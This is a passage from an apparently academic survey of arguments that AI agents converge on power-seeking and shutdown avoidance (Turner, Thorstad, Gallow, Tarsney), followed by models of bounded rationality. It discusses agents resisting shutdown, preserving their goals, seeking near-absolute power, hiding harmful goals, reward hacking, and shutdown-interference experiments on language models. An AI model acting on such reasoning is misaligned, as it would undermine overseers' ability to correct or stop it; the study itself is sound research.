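*V*\* is the highest total of discounted rewards the agent can get from *s*. *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, the power is 2/3, which is the average value of the larger of two such numbers. If it can choose among three such states, the power is 3/4.

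These figures depend on how likely each reward function is. If the agent is certain to be rewarded only for being shut down, the shutdown state has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore consider the different ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. They say that a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, whatever the starting rewards, at least as many shuffles count for it as against it.

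Suppose an agent can end up in any of ten states, shutdown or one of nine rooms, and stay there forever. It cares only about its average reward over an endless future, so rewards collected along the way don't matter. Across all the ways of assigning ten different rewards to these states, shutdown gets the highest reward in one tenth, and the agent avoids shutdown in the other nine tenths. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this and apply it to the video game Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single final screen and staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions favour staying alive, including many that have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

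The theorem can exclude some behaviour because it lets rewards depend only on states and not on every detail of a history.

Turner and colleagues note that their proofs cover only optimal policies in finite environments, while real agents are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. They also note that their result for endless futures concerns where an agent ends up, so a robot could still idle in a corner for a while before moving on. They conjecture, but don't prove, that agents who care a lot about the future tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Clark describes a later extension by Krakovna and Kramar, who consider an agent that has learned some goal compatible with its training. They argue mathematically, not from experiments, that this agent will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation.

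### How much follows about a real agent

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that predictions of catastrophe require much more than the claim that power is useful. They require that many agents will pursue power so far that, if they succeed, humanity will permanently lose control of its future. Thorstad uses himself as an example. He hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power doesn't necessarily destroy all its rivals, since it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them.

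Thorstad then argues that Turner's theorem doesn't supply the missing claim. The theorem is mainly about avoiding shutdown. An agent's tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop it if it was already trying to disempower them, but doesn't show that it would try. "Power" in the theorem also means only the ability to achieve one's goals, which an agent might want for a harmless purpose such as saving the whales.

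His next objection applies the same counting to a case where "Dreamland" replaces the shutdown state. Dreamland is a large group of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does nothing but count sheep. Suppose it has 91 states in the example with nine rooms, and the agent can stay in any of them. The highest of the hundred rewards then falls in Dreamland in 91 percent of the shuffles, so most reward functions favour going there. If this prediction is sound, adding Dreamland is an easy remedy for the danger. If it is unsound because a sensible agent would see that all 91 states amount to much the same thing as shutdown, then counting states was not a good way to predict the agent's behaviour. As with AIXI's dependence on a programming language, the answer changes with how someone chooses to describe the possibilities.

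Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, and shuffled versions of those values needn't be likely. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If he adds blackmailing and murdering her to his options, far more shuffles of his values favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some shuffles may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

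A defender of the argument therefore has to show that training could easily produce very bad goals. Thorstad discusses some small-scale failures, including an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes but was rewarded for having few visibly dry ones, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but in a place with many keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these systems are very simple, and that language models understand what people mean. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

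This exchange is weak evidence about what such a system would do. A model with harmless goals would probably refuse, but so would one with harmful goals and a reason to hide them. Thorstad himself notes that a system planning to disempower people would be unlikely to announce it. The answer does show that the model can tell which plans people would object to, which makes a crude misunderstanding less likely, but it doesn't show whether the model would act on that knowledge.

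### What randomly chosen desires favour

Gallow grants Bostrom's starting point. He imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires nobody knows. Her desires assign a number to each way the world could turn out, and he treats these numbers as random. He assumes that the average is the same for every outcome, and that a number is as likely to be a given amount above the average as the same amount below it. He also assumes that learning how much Sia likes one outcome reveals nothing about how much she likes the others.

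In a single decision between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. This holds whatever the acts are, so the forecaster should give each a probability of one half even if one is acquiring resources and the other is dancing the Macarena. With three or more acts the probabilities can differ, but in realistic cases, where Sia may also care about which act she performs, each of *n* acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the one she prefers. That minimum is 25 percent for three acts and 12.5 percent for four.

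Gallow does find some biases. If the numbers follow a bell curve, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act leads to a single outcome for certain and another gives even odds on four outcomes. The second act's value is an average of four independent numbers, so it typically falls half as far from the overall average as the certain act's value does. The certain act is therefore more often the best on a long list, and also more often the worst.

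Sia also tends to favour choices that lead to more choices. Suppose she can take a prize today or wait, with a different prize each day for five days. If she is equally likely to prefer any of the five, there is an 80 percent chance that today's prize isn't her favourite, so she will probably wait. But this isn't a bias towards survival. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying and the same choice again if she survives. If there are at most ten rounds, she can plan to stop at any one of them or to play them all, and ten of these eleven plans begin with roulette. If she is equally likely to pick each plan and sticks to the one she picks, she will very probably pull the trigger at least once.

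Gallow's analysis supports goal preservation more than any other subgoal. Suppose Sia can keep her desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. She may care about whether her desires change as well as what she gets, so there are three possible results, and she keeps her desires in two of them. If each result is equally likely to be her favourite, the probability that she keeps her desires is two thirds.

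*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to take the means to one of its goals. Even if this is right, it may not matter much for prediction. An agent that compares its options by its present goal will still often choose to keep that goal, because it would usually serve the goal less well if it later had a different one.

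Clark replies to Gallow that some incentives don't require a distribution over goals. If achieving a goal takes ten more days of operation, being shut down tomorrow makes success less likely, whatever the goal is. But he concedes that this shows only that an incentive exists, and that a prediction would also require knowing how strong it is.

### Tarsney's random agent

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to defend what is true in the thesis with fewer assumptions than either Turner or Gallow. His model has a finite number of possible outcomes, with at least three. The agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of them. Any strategy for the tree produces a lottery, a list of outcomes with their probabilities. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility because he doubts the usual argument for this, which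 is that agents that don't would suffer sure losses and disappear.

A "random agent" has a utility function that comes from a probability distribution with three properties:

- It is symmetric, so swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally probable function.
- It is regular, so it doesn't exclude any range of utility functions.
- There is no chance that the agent values all outcomes equally, since such an agent would have no goals.

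When two options are equally good, the agent picks one at random.

Tarsney then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Suppose we rank the situations an agent could be in, for example by how much money it would have. The ranking is weakly convergent if a random agent with two options is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the lower-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked one than the lower-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses the higher-ranked one with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every distribution with the three properties.

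Finally, he defines power as a wider set of available lotteries. In the simplest version, one situation gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. In Proposition 1, he states that this kind of power is strictly but not absolutely convergent. Suppose one road leads to a choice between Athens and Berlin, and another to a choice between Athens, Berlin and Cairo. Ignoring ties in its preferences, a random agent likes Cairo best with probability 1/3, in which case it takes the second road. Otherwise both roads are equally good and it tosses a coin. It therefore takes the second road with probability 1/3 + (1/2 × 2/3) = 2/3.

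The proof works similarly for lotteries. If the larger set contains a lottery that the smaller one lacks, some utility function rates that lottery above everything in the smaller set. Very similar utility functions do so too, and regularity gives them a positive probability. For an agent with any other utility function, the larger set still contains its favourite lottery from the smaller set, so at worst it is indifferent and tosses a coin to choose between the sets.

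A more demanding version requires the wider situation to let the agent improve on every lottery in the narrower one, whichever direction it wants to move in. According to Proposition 2, this kind of power is absolutely convergent. Suppose the narrow situation gives equal odds on three outcomes, and the wider one also lets the agent move up to ten percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. An agent with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 has an expected utility of 0.5 in the narrow situation, and can raise it to 0.6 in the wider one by moving ten points from its worst outcome to its best. Every agent that isn't indifferent among all three outcomes can gain in this way.

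Such an agent would also accept some risk to gain power. If trying to reach the wider situation could instead lead to the agent's worst outcome, it would still try whenever that risk was below one in six, since 5/6 × 0.6 = 0.5.

Tarsney argues that these propositions partly support the older claims about survival and information. A destroyed agent can do nothing further, and a surviving agent can usually have the same effect on the world by doing nothing. Free information never removes an option, because the agent can ignore it. The case for resources is weaker, because it requires that resources help with any goal at all.

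Gallow's results on survival look quite different from Tarsney's, but much of the difference comes from how each describes the choice. Suppose an agent can die now, or survive and then choose between *A*, *B* and doing nothing. Tarsney's idealisation treats dying as having the same result as surviving and doing nothing, so a random agent survives with probability 5/6. Gallow allows the agent to care about the difference, so there are four possible results. If each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the agent survives with probability 3/4. If survival brought no further choices, Gallow's figure would be one half. In both analyses, then, a random agent is more likely to survive than die when survival leads to more choices, but the size of the effect depends on details that the phrase "a wide range of goals" leaves out.

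Gallow also objects that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. Having birthday candles is never a disadvantage if getting them requires giving nothing up, but nobody predicts that robots will hoard them. Tarsney accepts that his first results are elementary. They apply directly only when an agent can gain options without losing any, which he admits is rarely or never true of real choices.

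### Why no measure of power ranks every choice

A measure of power that could rank any two situations would be more useful, but Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no such ranking can be even weakly convergent given only his three assumptions. The proof needs just one awkward pair of options.

With four possible outcomes, an agent can either remove one outcome of its choice and face even odds on the other three, or raise one outcome of its choice to a probability of 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 0 for one outcome and 1 for the other three, prefers to remove an outcome. Its expected utility is 1 if it removes the bad outcome and 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/6 if it raises a good one. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the other three, prefers to raise an outcome, because its expected utility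 is 1/2 if it raises the good outcome and 1/3 if it removes a bad one.

Now suppose that 99 percent of the probability is on agents very similar to the one that is easy to please, with each outcome equally likely to be the bad one, and the other 1 percent is spread over all other utility functions. This distribution meets all of Tarsney's conditions, and a random agent will almost certainly remove an outcome. If the 99 percent is instead on agents that are hard to please, a random agent will almost certainly raise one. Ranking either action higher therefore fails under one of the two distributions, and ranking them equal fails under both.

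As with the one-button machine, the prediction depends on how likely the forecaster thinks each kind of goal is, so she needs to know something about the process that gives agents their goals.

### When near-absolute power is within reach

Tarsney expects the thesis to predict more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation is better for any expected utility maximiser, so the problem with ranking disappears. Nobody is likely to have such power, but a small change in the available lotteries changes an agent's preferences only slightly, so almost complete power is almost as attractive.

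Suppose an agent could gain the power to give any one of the four outcomes a probability of 0.97, leaving 0.01 for each of the others. The hard-to-please agent would then have an expected value of 0.97, compared with 0.5 from its best earlier option. To get this power, it would accept a risk of up to 48 percent of ending with an outcome it values at 0. The easy-to-please agent would have an expected value of 0.99 with the power. If its alternative were to raise the probability of one outcome, for an expected value of 5/6, it would accept a risk of almost 16 percent. But if it could remove the one bad outcome, its expected value would already be 1, and it would decline the power even if the attempt carried no risk.

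Tarsney therefore argues that near-absolute power will tempt most expected utility maximisers unless they can already expect something very good without it, or the attempt is very costly. In a world with many strong agents, where none can hope for anything like absolute power and seeking it is dangerous, he thinks we may learn relatively little from the thesis. He considers a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power enough to worry about, but he doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals.

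An agent can also gain power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all defer to any suggestion. Each of them can decide the toppings, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and refuse to give way. A prediction that an AI would disempower people therefore also has to assume that its goals conflict with theirs.

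### Goals that an agent can finish

Convergent subgoals seem most compelling for open-ended goals, such as Iron Ore AI's goal of making pig iron. Continuing to operate always has some value for it, and so does a new furnace that will eventually produce more iron than it takes to build. An agent with a modest task seems safer. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, and hoarding resources or redesigning her mind would only delay her.

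However, a goal that an agent can finish doesn't always give it a reason to stop. Suppose a delivery robot gets a utility of 1 if the milk arrives by six o'clock and 0 otherwise, and nothing else matters to it. At half past five it is 99 percent sure that it left the milk at the right house. Going back to check would raise this to 99.9 percent, and a second check would raise it to 99.99 percent. The gains in expected utility are 0.009 and 0.0009, and later gains keep shrinking without reaching zero. As long as the robot can still raise the probability at all, it has a reason to keep checking and to stay switched on.

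A small penalty for effort changes this. If each check carries a penalty of 0.001, only the first is worthwhile, so the robot stops there. The deadline helps too, because nothing the robot does after six o'clock can affect whether the milk arrived on time. A goal of always having milk in the fridge limits the amount but not the time, so the robot would have work to do indefinitely. A forecaster therefore has to know whether the goal limits each of amount, time and effort, because a limit on one doesn't imply limits on the others.

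A designer could also build an agent that accepts any plan with at least a 99 percent chance of success, rather than one that maximises that chance. This agent doesn't need to raise its chance from 99 to 99.9 percent, but it could still choose an extreme plan. If an ordinary delivery has a 99.2 percent chance of success and seizing control of the whole street has a 99.95 percent chance, both plans are acceptable. The agent needs a further rule, such as choosing the plan that changes the least.

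### The dispute over self-limiting agents

Some people expect advanced agents to limit themselves roughly as living things do. Such an agent has several drives, each of which switches on when something runs low and off when the agent has enough. It might write articles to earn money for water, but it wouldn't try to own all the water in the world. Its partners can predict when it may turn against them, for example when it is thirsty and they stand between it and water. An agent with a single open-ended goal, by contrast, might cooperate for decades and then betray its partners for a tiny gain. If being a reliable partner is an advantage, self-limiting agents should do well in competition.

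Critics reply that a capable agent with such drives would also plan ahead. If it acts to make future shortages less likely, it has a reason to build up reserves and remove threats, and may behave much like an agent with an open-ended goal. If it never plans ahead, it will be poor at long and difficult tasks. Rivals could also exploit it by interfering with the signals that switch its drives on and off.

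How far the agent goes depends on whether it tries to minimise the risk of a shortage or only to keep it acceptably low. Suppose it acts only when the chance of running out of water this year is above 1 percent. It will plan and keep a reserve, but once the chance is down to 0.5 percent, it has no reason to take over the reservoir. The critics are right that planning ahead produces some convergent subgoals, but that doesn't mean the agent will pursue them without limit. Their point about competition is harder to answer, since agents that keep accumulating resources might eventually control more than those that stop. However, an agent that only tries to survive may do just as well as one that must also serve another goal. The argument also assumes that selection among rival agents, rather than their developers' choices, decides which agents will exist.

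Clark describes another exception, an agent that isn't sure its objective is right. Suppose an agent's plan scores 1 if it is good and −1 if it is bad, and a human overseer stops all bad plans but also 5 percent of good ones. A stopped plan scores 0. An agent that is certain its plan is good expects 0.95 with the overseer and 1 without, so it would prefer to act alone. An agent that is only 80 percent sure expects 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 with the overseer and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 without, so it would prefer to keep the overseer, as it would until it was about 95 percent sure. Clark notes that the result requires the agent to judge its own uncertainty well and the overseer to make reasonably good decisions.

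### Testing the thesis on shutdown

Clark calls it an open empirical question whether the most advanced AI systems internally represent shutdown as a bad outcome. An experimenter could give a language model a task, tell it that someone is about to turn it off or replace it, and record how often it interferes. The thesis alone doesn't imply any particular rate, because it doesn't specify the model's goal or how strongly the model pursues it. A supporter of the thesis could attribute interference in 20 percent of runs to a convergent subgoal or, if the model never interfered, could say that the drawbacks of resisting were too great.

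The thesis is better at predicting how the rate should change. If the model's goal is for the task to get done, it has a reason to interfere while the task is unfinished, but none once the task is certainly complete, and little if an equally capable successor will take over the work. If the model is trying to preserve its goals, it should resist a successor with different goals more than one with the same goals.

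Other explanations predict different patterns. Training may have rewarded the model for getting past obstacles in its tasks, and the model may treat the shutdown as another obstacle. Promising it a capable successor should then make little difference to whether it interferes. Or the prompt may be contradictory, containing both an instruction to finish the task and a notice of the shutdown. A clear statement that the shutdown takes priority should then remove most of the interference, though an agent that cared only about the task would still have the same reason to resist.

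Even a rate that falls to zero after such a statement has more than one explanation. The model's goal might be to follow all its instructions, not just to complete the task, in which case accepting the shutdown serves that goal. A high rate is also ambiguous if the prompt told the model to pursue its task at all costs, because the experimenter supplied a single-minded goal and the thesis is supposed to hold without one. To test whether most goals lead to resistance, the experimenter would have to vary the goals as well as the wording.

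## Models of agents with limited resources

The proofs by Turner and Tarsney concern agents that always choose the best option open to them, however much work it would take to find. Real agents have to stop looking at some point. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) gives the example of an antelope choosing which way to run from a predator. By the time the antelope had compared every possible path, the predator would probably have eaten it. Several theories describe bounded agents, and their predictions differ from those for an ideal agent with the same goal.

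### Stopping at a good enough option

Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, proposed in the 1950s that people with limited time look for an option that is good enough and then stop. He called this satisficing. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Subramanian, describes a satisficing agent as one that deliberates until it finds a solution that meets a preset "aspiration level".

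Suppose a man is choosing among four flats, which he would rate 5, 7, 9 and 6, and he will take the first one he rates at 7 or more. If he views them in that order, he takes the 7 and never sees the 9. If he views them in reverse, he sees the 6, then takes the 9. An ideal agent would take the 9 either way. If the order is random, the man gets the 9 only half the time, because he takes whichever of the two acceptable flats he sees first. To predict his choice, a forecaster who knows exactly how he would rate each flat also needs to know his aspiration level (here, 7) and the order of the viewings.

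For the delivery robot in the previous section, an ordinary delivery and seizing the whole street were both good enough. If the robot satisfices, it takes whichever of these plans it considers first, so its behaviour depends on where its search begins.

An aspiration level can itself be calculated. Suppose the values of flats are spread evenly between 0 and 1, there is no shortage of flats, and each viewing costs 0.02. If the searcher can already take a flat worth *a*, one more viewing brings an average improvement of (1 − *a*)²/2. This is more than the cost whenever *a* is below 0.8, so the searcher should take the first flat worth at least 0.8, which needs five viewings on average. If a viewing costs only 0.005, the level rises to 0.9 and the average to ten viewings. Anyone who knows the cost can check these numbers against what people do.

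Russell and Subramanian note that researchers calculated the best aspiration level for certain problems but kept the rest of the agent's design fixed. A limited machine might do better with a different kind of program.

### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian therefore ask which program a designer should install. In their notation, *V* is the average utility over a set **E** of environments the agent might face. A perfectly rational agent has the policy

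*f*opt = arg max over *f* of *V*(*f*, **E**),

where *f* can be any policy at all. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

*l*opt = arg max over *l* in ℒ(*M*) of *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**),

where *M* is a particular machine and ℒ(*M*) is the set of programs it can run. The second definition is always attainable, since some program on the machine must do at least as well as the rest.

A program that would eventually find the best move in every chess position is very bad at winning tournament games. An ordinary computer can run a program that searches every line to the end and picks the best move, but the program may take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and it loses when its clock runs out.

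The statistician I. J. Good suggested that an agent should choose the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision. But working out what to think about also takes time, and can be harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian avoid this by leaving the optimisation to the designer, who chooses one program for all the situations the agent will meet.

The program that does best on average can give a worse answer in a particular case than another program would have given. In an example from Russell and Subramanian, a machine has three procedures for choosing an action. The first takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and gives 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and gives 0.7. A signal to act comes at a random moment within ten seconds, and the machine then uses the best answer it has. Running only the third procedure produces an answer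 in time only if the signal comes in the last three seconds, so it averages 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the first and then the second averages 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. No other sequence does better, though running the second alone does equally well. But if the signal comes after nine seconds, the third procedure would have given 0.7 instead of 0.5.

An ideal agent would take the action worth 0.7 immediately, whatever the timing, but the bounded-optimal agent's choice depends on the machine's speed. With the same goal and a machine twice as fast, the agent gives different answers. Every best program then completes the third procedure if it has time, and the average rises to 0.455.

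A designer can do fairly well without knowing when the deadline will come. Russell and Subramanian describe a program that runs the best procedure for a deadline of one second, then for two, four, eight and so on. On a machine four times as fast, it does at least as well as a program designed for the actual pattern of deadlines does on the original machine.

Limits on memory can matter as much as limits on time. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. If the number of rounds is known, unlimited players betray each other in the last round, since nothing comes after it. They therefore have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Russell and Subramanian report a theorem by Abraham Neyman for players that are simple machines with a limited number of internal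 states. It shows that an almost entirely cooperative equilibrium exists for these players if the number of states grows less than exponentially with the number of rounds. Constant betrayal is also an equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't predict that they will cooperate. But a forecaster who assumed unlimited players would have ruled out cooperation.

For most realistic machines, though, nobody can work out what the best program does. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any of 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian say they can't yet identify which of these is best at chess. They prove their results for much simpler agents, such as a mail sorter that has to read each address before the next letter arrives.

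In models of bounded optimality, the utility function is external to the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and the best program needn't contain any representation of it. A mail-sorting program may be the best possible one for its machine even if it can't evaluate whether a shutdown would reduce the number of letters it sorts.

### The cost of departing from a default

Ortega and Braun describe a bounded agent whose choices vary at random. It starts with a default, a probability *p*₀(*x*) for each action *x*, which describes what it would do without deliberating. Deliberation shifts it towards better actions, but at a cost. It ends with the probabilities *p*(*x*) that maximise

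Σ(*x*) *p*(*x*)*U*(*x*) − (1/β) Σ(*x*) *p*(*x*) log(*p*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*)).

The first sum is the expected utility. The second measures how far the agent has moved from its default, and is zero if it hasn't moved. The resource parameter β sets how much each unit of movement costs, and *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes it as an exchange rate between information and utility. The solution is

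*p*(*x*) = *p*₀(*x*) · e^(β*U*(*x*)) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an agent has two actions, worth 1 and 0, and the default gives each a probability of one half. The agent chooses the better action with probability e^β/(e^β + 1), which is 0.5 if β is 0, 0.73 if β is 1 and 0.99 if β is 5. As β increases without limit, the probability approaches 1, so the ideal agent is the limiting case.

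An agent with β = 1 doesn't choose the better action every time because the added penalty for moving further from its default would exceed the gain in expected utility. Choosing the better action with a probability of 0.73 gives an expected utility of 0.73 minus a penalty of 0.11, for a net value of 0.62. Always choosing it would give 1 minus 0.69, for a net value of 0.31, and staying with the default would give 0.5.

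The logarithm follows from two assumptions about the resources needed to bring about a result. Less probable results require more resources, and making a change in two steps requires the same total as making it all at once. For example, narrowing four equally likely directions to one requires as much as first narrowing them to two and then to one. The amount required per unit of information depends on the device. Turning a coin to heads and turning a train to face north may each settle one bit, but turning the train takes much more work.

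This agent differs from an ideal one in ways an observer could measure. It makes more mistakes when less is at stake. With β = 5, it chooses the worse action about 0.7 percent of the time if the difference in utility is 1, but 38 percent of the time if the difference is 0.1. An ideal agent never chooses the worse action. The agent's choices also depend on its habits. If its default gives the better action a probability of only 0.1 and the difference in utility is 1, the agent chooses the better action 23 percent of the time with β = 1 and 94 percent with β = 5. So an agent that loses resources should drift back towards its default.

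If the agent had to solve this maximisation itself, it would face a harder problem than the ideal agent does. Ortega and Braun answer that the agent searches at random until its resources run out and keeps the best option it has found, without reasoning about its limits. An observer, rather than the agent, describes the pattern. With two equally likely actions, an agent that draws one at random finds the better one half the time. With two draws it succeeds 75 percent of the time, and with three, 87.5 percent. Each further draw adds less. In one calculation, the agent draws numbers from 1 to 10, mostly around 5, with a penalty of 0.02 per draw, and does best to stop after about 35 draws.

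Ortega and Braun prove that the results of such a search and the formula with β become nearly identical as resources grow. This result is weaker than it may seem, because both approach certainty of finding the best option anyway. With only a few draws, when the limits matter most, the theorem allows the two to differ considerably.

### An experiment with bus times

*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) applies bounded optimality to people. A researcher specifies the problem a person has to solve, the mental operations that person can use, and the time and effort each operation takes. The researcher then works out which strategy makes the best use of those operations and checks whether people make the errors this strategy would produce.

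One such error is anchoring. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an exact estimate. People's estimates tended towards the number on the wheel. The usual explanation is that people start from an anchor and don't move far enough away from it. If they stop because the gain in accuracy would no longer justify the extra time, they should adjust less when time matters more to them and further when errors have worse consequences.

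Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this with 30 people recruited online, and excluded six who misunderstood the task. Participants saw a bus timetable, ten examples of past departures and the time a passenger reached the stop, then predicted when he would get on a bus. A prediction earned up to 100 points. Participants lost 30 points per second in some rounds, 10 points per unit of error in others, and both or neither in the rest. Each participant made 20 predictions under each of the four conditions.

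On average, people behaved as though they started from a delay of about 7.5 minutes and moved 41 percent of the way to the actual delay. How far they moved depended on the costs:

| | Errors cost nothing | Errors cost points |
|---|---|---|
| Time costs nothing | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Time costs points | 19.6% | 42.5% |

Deducting points for time reduced the average adjustment from 50.7 to 31.0 percent, and deducting points for errors raised it from 31.6 to 50.1 percent. The effect of the time penalty is the best evidence against an ideal agent, which needs no time to think and so would make the same prediction with or without the penalty.

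The 41 percent figure alone is not good evidence of anchoring. The actual departure times were partly random, so even the best possible predictions would vary less than the actual delays and seem to stop short of them. The differences between conditions don't have this problem, because the experimenters assigned the patterns of delay independently of the costs.

The results also don't fit an agent that cares only about points. When people lost points for time but not for errors, such an agent would have clicked anywhere as quickly as possible, but people still moved 19.6 percent of the way. Many theories predict that people will be less careful when they hurry, but Lieder and colleagues report that a more detailed comparison favoured their model over several rivals. In a second experiment they supplied the anchor, and the penalties had the same effects. This counts against an earlier theory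 that people adjust only from anchors they come up with themselves.

*Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* reports another experiment, in which 99 people chose repeatedly between uncertain rewards, sometimes under time pressure. Under pressure, their choices depended less on the expected rewards, and they repeated earlier choices more often. Ortega and Braun's model predicts roughly this if the default is to repeat the last choice.

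### Inventing limits to fit the behaviour

A critic could say that bounded models are no improvement, because a modeller who is free to invent limits can fit any behaviour. Ortega and Braun's model does allow this. If the modeller uses the agent's action probabilities as the default and sets β to 0, the formula reproduces the behaviour exactly, whatever utility function the modeller has assumed. The planner that ignores its reward function and the utility function that fits every policy can fit any behaviour in the same way.

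Fixing the default removes only some of this freedom. The formula depends on β and *U* only through their product, so an agent with plenty of resources and mild preferences can behave exactly like one with few resources and strong preferences. When β is negative, the agent favours the actions with the lowest utility. A chess player who wants to win but has a β of −5 makes the same moves as one who wants to lose and has a β of 5.

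Ortega and Braun also let β differ from one step of a long decision to the next. They discuss the Allais paradox, in which people reverse their preferences between gambles in a way that expected utility theory forbids, and suggest that β may change with the context. That may well be right, but unless someone specifies beforehand when β changes and by how much, the suggestion could explain many other patterns equally well.

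Lieder and Griffiths concede much of the objection. They agree that infinitely many mental mechanisms could produce any given behaviour. They also write that researchers in the tradition of Tversky and Kahneman have often used "bounded rationality" loosely, without specifying the limits or how they restrict performance. They propose requiring the best strategy for the stated limits, which leaves far fewer candidate mechanisms. This helps only if the modeller can't adjust the limits afterwards.

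The best reply to the critic is to measure the limits separately and then test the model on new cases. Suppose an agent chooses the better of two actions 73 percent of the time when the difference in utility is 1 and the default is even. This gives β = 1, so the model predicts that the agent will choose the better action 88 percent of the time when the difference is 2. If the agent does so only 75 percent of the time, the prediction has failed. The modeller could fit both results by lowering β to 0.55 for the second case, but would then have chosen each β to match a result already observed, without predicting either.

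The two experiments on people partly answer the critic. The experimenters imposed the time costs or time pressure themselves, so they didn't have to infer these from the errors they wanted to explain. But Lieder and colleagues estimated the anchor in the bus experiment from the predictions themselves, and they mainly tested the direction of the effects. Neither experiment tried the harder test of taking a value measured in one task and using it unchanged to predict the size of an error in another. *Pause before action* applies Lieder's model of adjustment to a new task, judging whether more than half of a grid is black. Its first study simulates 500 people making the judgement 1,000 times each, which shows what the model implies for the new task but doesn't test it against real people's answers. A full reply to the critic therefore seems to be uncommon in practice, though tests of the direction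 of an effect are easier to find.

Researchers could do better with AI systems, because they can often look up or set a program's memory, computing budget and permissions. Hyland and colleagues compare two chess programs with the same goal. One stores positions it has met and the most successful move from each, and the other searches ahead. More memory and experience help only the first program, and more computing time per move helps only the second. These predictions can be tested by changing the programs' resources.

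Even an exactly known limit may not be enough. Leela's developers set the number of positions it searched but still couldn't explain why raising the number improved its results against humans. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that, more generally, existing theories explain why a limited agent might give up some performance to save resources, but not which limits to impose to get a particular set of abilities.

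### Limits that still leave an agent far ahead of people

Every agent anyone can build is bounded, so forecasters can't tell how capable an agent is just from knowing that it is bounded. Under Ortega and Braun's formula, an agent with β = 20 whose default policy gives equal probability to two actions, worth 1 and 0, chooses the worse one about twice in a billion choices. That agent is still bounded, but few people are that reliable at anything. Similarly, Deep Blue beat the world chess champion even though it couldn't search the game to its end.

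Hyland and colleagues call an agent bounded relative to a set of goals if some constraint prevents it from achieving all of them perfectly or without cost. A calculator is practically perfect at the arithmetic it supports, but it is bounded if the goals include proving theorems. So an agent may fall far short of an ideal agent across a wide range of goals and still outperform every human at the few that matter in a given situation.

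Limits on individual agents also don't carry over to groups. Hyland and colleagues recommend building large systems from deliberately limited agents, partly because groups such as firms and scientific communities can do things that none of their members can. They argue that this would make AI safer, since people could restrict and check each part. They add that the agent coordinating the others must be limited too, or the system would again have a single member with broad powers.

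Having fewer resources does not necessarily make an agent safer. Suppose a program's default is to ask before deleting files 90 percent of the time, but deleting them without asking would yield 1 more unit of utility. Under Ortega and Braun's formula, where a lower β represents a more limited agent, the program asks 77 percent of the time if β is 1 and only 6 percent if β is 5. The more limited program is safer in this case, but it would be more dangerous if the default were to delete files without asking and asking yielded more utility.

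### Recent uses for AI agents

Some recent work on AI agents borrows the term "bounded" without deriving predictions from it. *Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) defines bounded alignment, by analogy with bounded rationality, as behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. This definition doesn't limit the agent's resources. Minai argues that a generally intelligent agent can't be perfectly aligned because useful qualities such as autonomy and creativity also enable it to deceive and disobey. That argument relies on the agent's abilities, and he expects such agents to have vast computing resources.

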